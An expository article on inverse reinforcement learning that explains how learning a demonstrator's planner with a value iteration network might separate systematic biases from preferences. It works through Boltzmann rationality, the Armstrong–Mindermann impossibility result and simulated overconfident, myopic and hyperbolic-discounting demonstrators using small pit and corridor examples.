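# Learning a person's planner with a differentiable network in order to infer their reward

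## Why learn how a person plans in order to infer what they want?

Learning a demonstrator's planner is an approach to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from what they do. This inference requires a model of how wants lead to actions. Most IRL programs assume in advance that the person acts optimally, or optimally with some random error. A program can instead learn the model from the person's own behaviour, including their mistakes, and then use it to infer what they want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network as the model of planning.

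People are bad at writing down what they want. A designer who specifies a goal by hand tends to leave something out, and a machine that pursues that goal can do damage as a result. Inferring what people want from their behavior is a way around this problem. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) also mentions applications such as predicting where a pedestrian will walk and helping someone steer a robot arm from a distance. Copying a person's actions would be simpler, but the machine would repeat the person's errors, whereas a machine that knows what the person wanted can try to do better.

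### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Researchers in this field describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after each action), a reward function, and a horizon (the number of steps the task lasts). In an example from a 2017 essay by Steinhardt and Evans on how IRL goes wrong, the states are a car's possible locations and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and the transition probabilities describe how the car responds. The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, according to how much the demonstrator wants it. Everything except the reward makes up the world model.

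A policy gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Discounting shrinks a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay; at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. An optimal policy earns the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. To find one, it is enough to know Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The Bellman equation defines Q in terms of itself:

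Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here T is the transition probability, the sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states it might lead to. The value iteration algorithm starts from a guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge.

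Ordinary reinforcement learning learns a policy from a reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour. In the Bayesian version, the observer begins with a prior over reward functions and scores each candidate by the probability that a demonstrator with that reward would have taken the observed actions. A reward function alone doesn't predict actions, so computing this probability also requires a planner, the function that takes a world model and a reward and returns a policy.

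### The Boltzmann rule

Perfect optimality is an awkward planner to assume. If the demonstrator always picks the best option, every choice becomes a hard constraint: the chosen option must be worth at least as much as each alternative. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show this as the limiting case of a softer model. With hard constraints, a single slip of the hand is enough to rule out the true reward function. The usual softer model is the Boltzmann rule:

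P(a | s) ∝ exp Q(s, a)

The demonstrator is more likely to choose better actions but could choose any action. If two actions differ in value by 1, the demonstrator takes the better one 73% of the time; if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Many versions multiply Q by a parameter β, which sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the choices are uniformly random, and as β grows they approach optimality. A demonstrator who follows the rule is called "Boltzmann-rational", or more loosely "noisily rational". Chan, Critch and Dragan call this the most popular stochastic model in reward inference in *Human irrationality* (2021).

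IRL uses this choice rule partly because it inherited it from much older work. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) credits the rule to Luce (1959), and economists know the same formula as the multinomial logit. With only two options, it becomes the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. The rule also suited the data. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues wanted to model route preferences from records of real driving, which are noisy and imperfect. A probabilistic model can allow for a driver's occasional wrong turn.

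Theoretical arguments also support the Boltzmann rule. Jeon and colleagues start from a satisficer, someone whose choices on average come within some margin of the best. The distribution over choices that fits this description and assumes nothing else (the maximum-entropy distribution) is the Boltzmann distribution, with a wider margin giving a lower β. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a second derivation, by Ortega and Braun, in which the rule is the best policy for an agent that is initially indifferent between its actions and has limited energy to investigate them. Rohin Shah, first author on the 2019 paper, argued more simply in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan that a usable model has to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one, and that the Boltzmann rule is a reasonable way to do both.

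The rule is still standard, for example in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. There, the chance of preferring one answer depends on β times the difference in reward. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that practitioners typically hold β constant, which amounts to treating every departure from the reward as uniform random noise.

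### How a fixed planner turns a bias into a preference

People also err in consistent directions, which is a much worse problem than noise for an observer trying to infer their preferences. Suppose a demonstrator can reach a destination by a shortcut that passes a pit or by a detour. Taking the detour reduces their reward by 1, and falling into the pit reduces it by 10. The true chance of falling in is 0.2, but the demonstrator believes it is 0.05.

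The demonstrator believes the chance of slipping is 0.05, so they expect an average penalty of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 from the shortcut. That is less than the penalty of 1 for going round, so they take it. The true chance is 0.2, which makes the average penalty 0.2 × 10 = 2, so they should have gone round. Suppose an observer knows the true chance of slipping but not the pit penalty c. If the observer assumes optimal planning, they infer that 0.2 × c < 1, so c is below 5. An observer who knows about the false belief uses 0.05 × c < 1 instead and infers only that c is below 20. The second bound is looser but correct, since c is 10. The first is wrong because it treats the demonstrator's mistake about probability as a weaker aversion to the pit.

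A machine that acted on the first answer would harm the demonstrator. That answer puts the pit's cost below 5, which would make the shortcut the better route, so the machine would send the demonstrator past the pit every time. The shortcut actually costs 2 on average, while the detour costs 1.

More observations of the same kind do not help. Suppose a second place has the same pit, but the detour costs only 0.4. The demonstrator goes round, because 0.4 is less than 0.5. The observer who assumes optimal planning now places the pit cost between 2 and 5, and the observer who knows about the false belief places it between 8 and 20. With enough different detours, the first observer's estimate would approach 2.5, a quarter of the true cost, and the demonstrator's behaviour would still look consistent with optimal planning.

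Boltzmann noise makes the first observer less misled by a single observation, but it doesn't explain repeated mistakes well, because the noise should average out while the bias recurs every time. With β = 1 and the true pit cost of 10, the rule gives the shortcut a probability of 27%. If the demonstrator takes it ten times out of ten, the probability of that sequence is about two in a million. A pit cost of 2 makes the same ten choices over 6,000 times more likely. As Shah explained to Filan, a Boltzmann observer who keeps the true reward has to believe that the person flips a coin each time and it keeps coming up tails, so it is easier to conclude that the person wanted the bad action.

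The pit is one example of a more general problem. Reddy and colleagues showed in a simulated grid world that standard IRL fails to learn a misguided demonstrator's reward when it assumes the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics are correct. Mistaken beliefs of this kind are fairly common. For instance, people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when judging a projectile's path. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, raise the same concern about people who give feedback to a robot while holding wrong beliefs about how the robot's world works.

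Biases unrelated to probability cause the same problem. Steinhardt and Evans worked through an example of procrastination in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A fully rational agent would do the task on the first day or never. So after six days of waiting, an observer who assumes optimal planning plus noise becomes very confident that Alice does not care about the task. When she finally does it, the observer's estimate returns to roughly where it was before the first day, because heavy noise is now the best explanation for the whole sequence. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to what is immediate, never becomes confident that she does not care.

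A model can predict a person's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about what they value. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). Laidlaw and Dragan argue in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) that if the Boltzmann rule cannot explain someone's behaviour even when the reward is known, inverting the rule will not recover the correct reward. Chan and colleagues found in simulations that treating a biased demonstrator as noisily rational, a default assumption, can be worse than making no inference and keeping the prior, although the experimenters chose the simulated people's biases.

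### From a named bias to a learned planner

One remedy is to write the bias into the planner. Earlier researchers did this one bias at a time: Evans and colleagues modeled hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs, Majumdar and colleagues (2017) sensitivity to risk, and Reddy and colleagues false dynamics. This works well if they choose the right bias, but the wrong choice can make the inference worse than assuming no bias. For example, suppose the observer at the pit suspects a bias but gets its direction wrong, and assumes that the demonstrator puts the chance of slipping at 0.4. The observer then infers a pit cost below 2.5, which is further from the truth than the cost inferred by assuming no bias.

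Shah and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. An observer who instead explains this behaviour with hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. A machine acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

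Identifying a person's biases correctly is difficult. Chan and colleagues mention scope insensitivity, the illusion of control and loss aversion alongside discounting and noise, and add that people show a mix of irrationalities, some not yet discovered. Shah and colleagues concede that anyone who knew all the biases should use that knowledge, and they propose learning the planner for cases where some biases are unknown.

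The method models the demonstrator's policy as π = D(w, r), where w is the world model, r is the reward function and D is the planner, which contains the biases. In the pit example, r contains the penalty of 10, w contains the true slipping chance of 0.2, and D plans as if that chance were 0.05. Filan pressed Shah on why a false belief should count as a fault of planning. Shah answered that one can view the planner as first turning the true world model into a bad one and then planning with the bad one.

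The split is useful because what a person wants changes from one task to the next, while their way of planning should stay much the same across similar tasks. Suppose the observer had watched the demonstrator near a pit with a known penalty of 10, and had seen them switch to the detour once its penalty fell below 0.5. The observer could then infer the belief of 0.05 and use it at other pits whose penalty is unknown.

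Shah and colleagues proposed to do this without telling the program what kind of mistake to look for. They replaced D with a neural network that has the same inputs and output, and trained it to reproduce the demonstrator's policies. The network is a differentiable planner, meaning that the program can calculate how a small change in the reward would change the network's policy. The program can therefore also search for the reward that makes this policy match the observed one. They tried the method on simulated demonstrators with five different biases.

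Filan made the fair objection that human biases are so many and so strange that perhaps we should assume as little as possible, as the Boltzmann rule does, rather than learn the planner. Shah said he had come to agree with most of this, but he still expected the rule to need more data than a model with the right biases, and probably to infer the wrong reward when mistakes are systematic, as they are at the pit. A learned planner needs assumptions too, because if D can be any function, no amount of behaviour is enough to separate bias from preference, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018.

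## Why can behaviour alone not separate a bias from a preference?

The demonstrator at the pit takes the shortcut whenever the penalty for the detour is more than 0.5, which is their believed chance of slipping (0.05) multiplied by the penalty for falling in (10). A belief of 0.2 and a pit penalty of 2.5 give the same product, so an observer could not tell the two pairs apart from the demonstrator's choices at any number of forks.

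Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem is completely general. They assume the observer fully knows the environment and the policy π, which is everything that data could supply, and so can already predict every action. The observer must still split π into a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) = π. (Their p is the D of Shah and colleagues with the world model held fixed.) They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π.

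So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. In Bayesian IRL, the probability of a behaviour given a reward is an average over the possible planners, weighted by each planner's prior probability. An observer with no prior opinion about planners can't compute this average because they have no weights. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's argument that what ought to be never follows from what is without a further assumption.

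### Four accounts of the same two choices

In the earlier example, the demonstrator takes the shortcut at the fork where the detour's penalty is 1 and goes round at the fork where it is 0.4. Each row below reproduces both choices. The last column shows what would happen if a machine that knows the true slipping chance of 0.2 took over and maximised the inferred reward.

| Planner | Reward | What the machine does, and the true expected cost |
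|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, believes 0.05 (the truth) | Pit −10, detours −1 and −0.4 | Goes round both times: 1.4 |
| Maximises reward, believes 0.2 (optimal) | Pit −2.5, detours −1 and −0.4 | Shortcut, then detour: 2.4 |
| Ignores reward, follows a fixed list of moves | Zero everywhere, or anything else | With zero reward, has no reason to prefer any route |
| Minimises reward, believes 0.05 | Pit +10, detours +1 and +0.4 | Shortcut both times: 4 |

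The minimiser, though implausible, makes the same choices as the demonstrator. At the fork with the worse detour, its expected reward is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for the shortcut and 1 for the detour, so it takes the shortcut. At the other fork, the values are 0.5 and 0.4, so it takes the detour. For any planner and reward, flipping the sign of both leaves the behaviour unchanged. A machine that inferred the flipped reward and maximised it on the demonstrator's behalf would choose the worse route at both forks.

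Armstrong and Mindermann build an even simpler account with a planner that looks optimal. The planner picks the action with the largest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever action the person takes in each state and 0 for every other action, so the account treats none of the person's actions as mistakes.

They also give a less artificial example in which opposite rewards could explain the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be going by the probabilities. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he has the better cards. For this one hand, the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. Reading the algorithm in Alice's head might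 show which reward she has, if we could be sure what its variables stood for. We could also watch her play a hand where she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting that hand requires assumptions too.

IRL researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change any choice and does no harm. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has seen optimal behaviour in enough different environments. The ambiguity between a bias and a preference may remain however many environments the observer sees, because the observer doesn't know that the behaviour is optimal.

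This ambiguity can also lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that for any policy the machine follows, there is a reward under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible. This again follows from the sign flip. However far a policy is above the worst possible result under R, it is equally far below the best possible result under −R. Its losses under the two rewards therefore add up to the whole distance between best and worst, so at least one must be half of that or more. At the fork, a machine that can't tell R from −R might as well choose at random.

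### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Every science has this problem in some form, since endless hypotheses fit any set of data, and scientists usually deal with it by preferring the simple ones. The paper argues, surprisingly, that this remedy fails here. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object.

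Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour produce the policy when run together, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Adding a few lines to a program for the policy turns it into the reward-ignoring planner, or into the reward that gives 1 for whatever the person does. These degenerate pairs are therefore within a few lines of the shortest possible explanation. The sign-flipped version of the true pair differs from it by only a couple of minus signs. These lengths depend on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest program, but the operations involved are short in any ordinary language.

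Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with weaker support, that the true pair is much longer than the degenerate ones. They argue that a full account of someone's biases must state how large each bias is in every situation, and that people disagree between cultures, and even with themselves, about what counts as a mistake. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one. But a person's policy is also enormously complicated, and their argument doesn't rule out that the true planner and reward are the shortest way to generate it. Even then, the degenerate pairs would be only slightly longer, and so would the twin with the opposite reward.

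Obvious repairs don't solve the problem. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the planner that ignores its reward, because it runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the planner that takes immediate rewards. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex still allows someone to use one degenerate pair in half of the states and another in the rest.

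The result is about shortest programs, so it doesn't carry over exactly to neural networks. A network that ignored the reward would have to memorise the right moves for each task separately, which is hard when one modest network must cover thousands of tasks. The sign flip, however, is a worse problem for networks than for shortest programs. A network typically starts by multiplying its inputs by weights, so reversing the sign of both the reward and the weights that multiply it leaves every later number in the network unchanged. The standard complexity penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which doesn't depend on their signs, so the two solutions tie exactly. Shah and colleagues used that penalty on the network and put none on the rewards.

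When nothing in training favoured one split between bias and preference over another, a network trained together with the rewards from a random start predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves in altered mazes 72.4% of the time. This was better than any other method tested, but planning with the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward.

### What Shah and colleagues assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that the observer could not derive from any observation. Shah and colleagues accept this and try to make only a few. They always make assumption 1, and add either 2a or 2b.

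**Assumption 1: the demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments.** This excludes a planner that is just a list of unrelated moves, one for each task. A list that covers two forks doesn't predict the move at a third, whereas a single simple planner has to respond to the detour's penalty. The assumption does not exclude the sign-flipped twin, which fits every fork equally well, or the optimal planner with a pit penalty of 2.5.

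The paper calls the assumption strong. People plausibly plan in the same way across variations of one task, but they may use different rules of thumb in different domains and therefore have different biases. The strength of a single bias can also vary. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and this anchoring effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner learned from chocolate purchases would therefore be slightly wrong about wine purchases.

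It is also unclear what "the same way" means. Shah told Filan that he couldn't write down a formal definition, because a planner that does one thing when the ball is on top of the vase and something unrelated otherwise is technically still one planner. He wanted a reasonable or simple planner that covers all the tasks. In practice this meant using one network for all of them and relying on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. Shah argued that all learning from experience needs something similar, or we could never dismiss the hypothesis that an invisible god will switch off the sun tomorrow. That seems to me a good defence of using simplicity at all, but simplicity failed to identify the reward above, so assumption 1 needs to be combined with another assumption.

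**Assumption 2a** is that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In training, this means starting the network as an optimal planner. The assumption excludes the minimiser and any planner that ignores the reward. The paper describes it as weaker than the usual assumption of Boltzmann rationality because it allows systematic mistakes.

Favouring near-optimal planners does not recover the cost of the pit, because an optimal planner with a pit cost of 2.5 fits both choices. Sometimes behaviour does expose a mistake. Suppose two paths pass the same pit, with true slipping chances of 0.2 and 0.1, and the demonstrator believes the chance is 0.05 on both. On either path, they take a detour only if it costs less than 0.5. An optimal planner would have a different threshold for each path, since one is twice as dangerous as the other, so the observer must conclude that the demonstrator has a false belief.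 But the smallest errors that fit the behaviour are a shared belief between 0.1 and 0.2, which implies a pit cost between 2.5 and 5, when the true cost is 10. An observer who favours near-optimal planners will tend to underestimate a bias like this one and therefore get the reward wrong.

**Assumption 2b** is that the observer knows the demonstrator's reward in some of the tasks. This is much more powerful. In the earlier example, where the pit has a known penalty of 10, the observer can work out the demonstrator's belief of 0.05 and, by assumption 1, apply it to pits whose penalty is unknown. The observer can also rule out an optimal planner, which would have switched to the detour at 2 rather than 0.5. If a second pit has a known penalty of 20 and the demonstrator switches there at 1, the observer can also rule out a planner that ignores the reward.

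Tasks with known rewards are hard to find, and Shah called this version "unrealistic in practice" in the interview. We often know roughly what someone wants, but the method needs exact numbers. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, a trick from experimental economics. Twice as much money is rarely worth exactly twice as much to anyone. But two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility and wants the prize. Filan conceded that an experimenter can only hand out so many tickets. The trick also works only if people treat probabilities correctly, and the demonstrator at the pit doesn't. Lottery tickets can reveal impatience or short-sightedness, but experimenters who use them must assume part of the rationality they might want to measure.

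### Is it a problem only in theory?

When the paper appeared, Shah expected the impossibility result to be a problem in theory but not in practice, although he had come to doubt that a learned planner was the way around it. He was thinking of the other "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, according to which no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Engineers ignore those theorems because the problems they meet are nothing like that average.

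*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, an essay about the same theorem, acknowledges that the result looks highly theoretical, since most of the time it's obvious what other people want. It gives the example of a company trying to remove clickbait from its feeds. The programmers collect examples, train a network to recognise how people engage with them, label the candidates it finds, retrain it, and audit the results. This could well work, but clickbait is roughly something that people click on and wouldn't really want to see, so every label is a judgement about someone's preferences as distinct from their behaviour. The programmers can make these judgements because people share most of their assumptions about each other. The essay warns that these assumptions are a messy product of evolution and may fail when the network is given a new kind of material, or when the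 users differ from the programmers. Programmers who think they are only debugging won't notice that they are adding assumptions.

One reader of the essay objected that if a program assumed people have simple values and act fairly competently, its answers would at least be wrong instead of meaningless, and someone could then refine them. The reply was that assuming simple values pushes the program towards concluding that people have no preferences at all, and that most of the work is in describing human competence properly.

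These positions are close, since all of them accept that a program needs assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is no reason for despair. The practical question is whether an assumption that engineers can supply is good enough. Assumption 2a is easy to supply and keeps the program away from the worst answers, but the penalty it infers for the pit is still wrong by a factor of two to four.

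### Several imperfect demonstrators, and demonstrators who are still learning

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (May 2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the vague assumption that a demonstrator is "close to optimal" with a number. They observe several imperfect demonstrators who share a reward, and specify an upper limit on how far each one's behaviour falls short of the best possible. Each limit rules out the rewards under which that demonstrator would have fallen further short, and the program keeps the rewards that satisfy every limit.

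The pit example shows how this can work when nobody acts optimally. The demonstrator who takes the shortcut to avoid a detour of 1 loses 1 on average, because the shortcut's average cost is 2. If the observer sets a limit of 1 on the average loss, the pit cost c must satisfy 0.2 × c − 1 ≤ 1, so c is at most 10. An overcautious person who believes the chance of slipping is 0.4 expects the shortcut to cost 4, so they take a detour of 3 instead and also lose 1 on average. The same limit gives 3 − 0.2 × c ≤ 1, so c is at least 10. The choices of these two people, who have opposite biases, together show that c is exactly 10, and the observer doesn't need a model of either bias.

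However, the result depends entirely on the declared limits. If the limit for the first person is set at 0.5, c comes out at 7.5 or less, which excludes the true value. Kim and colleagues assume that the declared limits never exclude a true reward, but to know that someone lost exactly 1 at the pit, one would already have to know the pit's penalty. Generous limits avoid excluding the true reward, but they also leave more candidate rewards. No limit can rule out a reward that is equal everywhere, because it makes all behaviour optimal, so the method needs further steps to avoid choosing it.

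*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* does not assume that the demonstrator's way of acting stays fixed, so it drops assumption 1. Its example is someone who tries films of many genres before finding out that they like thrillers best. The demonstrator at the pit might likewise slip a few times and raise their belief from 0.05 towards 0.2. A single planner fitted to their whole history would describe neither their early nor their later behaviour.

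How much an observer can recover then depends on how the person learns. The paper first considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per step shrinks to zero. The observer can do nearly as well as this learner by guessing that the latest choice was the best one. But no method is guaranteed to recover the size of the rewards, because someone who has settled on thrillers no longer shows whether comedy was a close second. A learner who follows the Boltzmann rule reveals more. If they keep choosing comedies 27% of the time, and β is 1, the observer can infer that thrillers are better by 1, and the paper proves that the average error of such estimates shrinks over time. Both results require the learner's mistakes to fade, at least on average, so neither applies to someone who passes the pit a few times without slipping and never corrects the belief of 0.05.

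## How does a value iteration network represent a biased planner?

Shah and colleagues needed a network that would plan the same way on thousands of different maps, as assumption 1 requires, so they chose a value iteration network (VIN), whose layers repeat the steps of the value iteration algorithm. Tamar, Wu and colleagues designed the VIN to copy optimal behaviour (*Value Iteration Networks*, 2016), so it has no separate part for representing mistakes. It can represent a bias only through quantities that the algorithm already uses: the chances of each outcome, the discount, the number of iterations and the rewards.

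### Value iteration in a corridor

Value iteration splits the Bellman equation into two steps and repeats them:

Qₙ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Vₙ(s′)

Vₙ₊₁(s) = max Qₙ(s, a)

The maximum is over the actions a. If V₀ is zero everywhere, Vₙ(s) is the most reward a planner can expect to collect in n steps from s.

Take a corridor of five cells, with a reward of 10 for each step spent in cell 5 and nothing elsewhere. The demonstrator can move left, move right or stay. A move succeeds with probability 0.8. Otherwise the demonstrator slips sideways into the corridor wall and remains where they are. With γ = 0.9, three iterations give these values:

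| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| V₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 19 |
| V₃ | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 15.0 | 27.1 |

The first iteration sets each cell's value to its reward. In the second iteration, the best action in cell 5 is to stay, which is worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. The best action in cell 4 is to move right, which is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 7.2. In the third iteration, the value of cell 4 rises to 0.9 × (0.8 × 19 + 0.2 × 7.2) = 15.0, and cell 3 gets its first nonzero value, 0.9 × 0.8 × 7.2 = 5.2.

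To choose an action, the planner applies the first formula once more and compares the results. In cell 2, moving right is now worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 5.2 = 3.7 and the other actions are worth zero, so the demonstrator should go right. In cell 1, every action is still worth zero. Information about a reward travels one cell per iteration, so three iterations can guide only someone within three moves of the reward.

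### The same steps as a network

A convolution computes a new map from an old one. For each cell, it multiplies the numbers in that cell and its neighbours by a small square of weights, called a kernel, and adds up the results. Networks that recognise images are mostly built from convolutions. Tamar and colleagues noticed that when every move leads to a nearby cell, value iteration computes the value of an action in the same way, as a weighted sum of nearby values.

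They therefore gave each action its own kernel. Each kernel produces its own map, or channel, which holds the value of that action at every cell. Taking the largest number across the channels at each cell gives the new value map, and the network feeds this map back in together with the reward map. It does so K times. Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, write the calculation with one kernel for rewards and one for values:

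Q(a, s) = Σ [Wᵣ(a, δ) R(s + δ) + Wᵥ(a, δ) V(s + δ)]

new V(s) = max Q(a, s)

Here δ runs over the cell itself and its eight neighbours. In the corridor, Wᵣ has a weight of 1 on the cell itself. For the action "right", Wᵥ has a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on the neighbour to the right and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 on the cell itself. For "stay", Wᵥ has a weight of 0.9 on the cell itself. With these weights the network reproduces the table above exactly.

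Because every step is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust the weights until the network's moves match the demonstrator's, so nobody has to set them by hand. Tamar and colleagues used ten channels, so the repeated part has only 2 × 9 × 10 = 180 weights, which are the same for every cell and every iteration.

Before the repeated part, ordinary convolutional layers turn the description of the task into the reward map R, which is internal to the network and need not equal the demonstrator's reward. After the repeated part, a final layer computes, for each move, a weighted sum of the channel values at the demonstrator's cell, and makes the move's probability proportional to the exponential of that sum. If the weights only multiply each action's value by β, this is the Boltzmann rule, so the network can also represent random error.

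Walls are harder to represent. Moving right has a different result beside a wall than in the open, but the same kernel applies to every cell, so it can't represent the difference. Tamar and colleagues found that their network handled this through its internal reward map, which was very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere. In such a network, a plan can pass through a wall but incurs a large penalty for doing so.

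A VIN can plan badly even when it is given a lot of resources. Ishida and Henriques trained one on 4,000 mazes and found that in 24.6% of cells, it failed to score every possible move above every move into a wall. Their own design, which predicts separately which moves are possible, failed in 1.6% of cells. The VIN also often stopped moving when it reached a cell with a higher value than its neighbours. This is a problem for an observer who wants to learn a person's mistakes, because the network also makes its own.

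### What the network could do in 2016

Tamar and colleagues trained their networks on 5,000 random maps with seven shortest paths on each, then tested them on new maps. They compared the VIN with two "reactive" networks, which chose a move from an image of the map without any repeated planning step. One was a standard convolutional network, and the other was a fully convolutional network, the kind used to label every pixel in an image. A run succeeded if it reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

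| Size of map | VIN | Convolutional | Fully convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

The reactive networks predicted single moves about as well as the VIN. On the largest maps, the fully convolutional network got 9% of moves wrong and the VIN got 11%. But the VIN's errors fell in places where they mattered less, while the reactive networks learned the easy stretches of a path and failed somewhere on the harder ones.

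Sharing the weights between iterations also helped. When Tamar and colleagues gave each iteration its own weights, success on 16 × 16 maps fell from 99.3% to 95.6%. With a fifth of the training data, the same change lowered it from 98.2% to 91.9%. A network with separate weights can represent everything the shared version can, but it has many more weights to learn.

The VIN's advantage over the reactive network was smaller outside grids. When the task was to find a page in a children's edition of Wikipedia by following links, the VIN succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries from the root page and the reactive network on 1,025. From a random page, where a plan was more useful, the VIN succeeded on 346 of 4,000 queries and the reactive network on 304. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (2024) later reported that the original design succeeded less than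 40% of the time on 100 × 100 mazes, even when the route was short. A deeper network whose kernel varies did much better.

The grid results are encouraging for assumption 1, because a VIN trained on one set of maps plans sensibly on others, which it could not do by memorising moves. But the demonstrators all took shortest paths, so the results don't show that a VIN can copy someone who plans badly.

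### Overconfidence, underconfidence and myopia

Shah and colleagues made their five biased demonstrators by altering value iteration. Two of them misjudge the probability of a move's most likely result, which the overconfident demonstrator overestimates and the underconfident one underestimates. On the 2019 grids, a failed move sends the demonstrator off at a right angle, so the overconfident one takes short routes beside penalties, and the underconfident one makes long detours around penalties it would probably never have touched.

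The demonstrator at the pit, who believed that the chance of slipping was 0.05 when it was 0.2, is overconfident in this sense. In the corridor, the same person believes that moves succeed with probability 0.95, so the second iteration gives cell 4 a value of 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.6 instead of 7.2. The third iteration gives cell 4 a value of 16.6 instead of 15.0, and cell 3 a value of 7.3 instead of 5.2. The error grows with distance because each further move multiplies it again.

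Suppose this person is in cell 3 with three steps left and rejects a sure reward of 6 to walk down the corridor, which is really worth 5.2. As with the pit, an observer who assumes the person plans correctly mistakes the bias for a preference and infers that the reward in cell 5 is more than 11.6, when it is 10.

Only the kernel weights have to change to represent this person. For the action "right", the weight on the right-hand neighbour goes from 0.72 to 0.855, and the weight on the cell itself from 0.18 to 0.045. An underconfident person who believes the success rate is 0.6 would have weights of 0.54 and 0.36. They would value cell 3 at 2.9 and take a sure reward of 4 when they should have walked. Both biases fit the network well because, like the weights, they affect every cell and iteration in the same way.

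The myopic demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead. Shah and colleagues intended this as a simple model of a person with limited time to think. In value iteration, it means stopping early. Suppose we add a reward of 1 per step in cell 1 of the corridor, and the demonstrator starts there. A demonstrator who runs three iterations gets no information about the 10 in cell 5, so they will make the same short plan at every step and stay in cell 1 indefinitely. With ten iterations, they will walk to cell 5.

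So K is the natural place to represent myopia, but the programmer fixes K before training, and gradient descent can't change it. A network with K = 10 has to imitate a three-step planner in some other way, for example by shrinking the weights in Wᵥ so that distant rewards fade faster. With a discount factor of 0.5, the network correctly predicts that the demonstrator stays in cell 1. But if the reward in cell 5 were 1,000 instead of 10, the network would predict that the demonstrator goes down the corridor. A real three-step planner would still stay in cell 1, because it ignores any reward more than three steps away.

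### Hyperbolic discounting

The remaining two demonstrators discount the future hyperbolically. A reward that is d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the strength of the bias. With k = 1, a reward one step away counts for a half, two steps away for a third, and ten steps away for an eleventh. Because the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, people who discount this way change their minds as a reward gets close.

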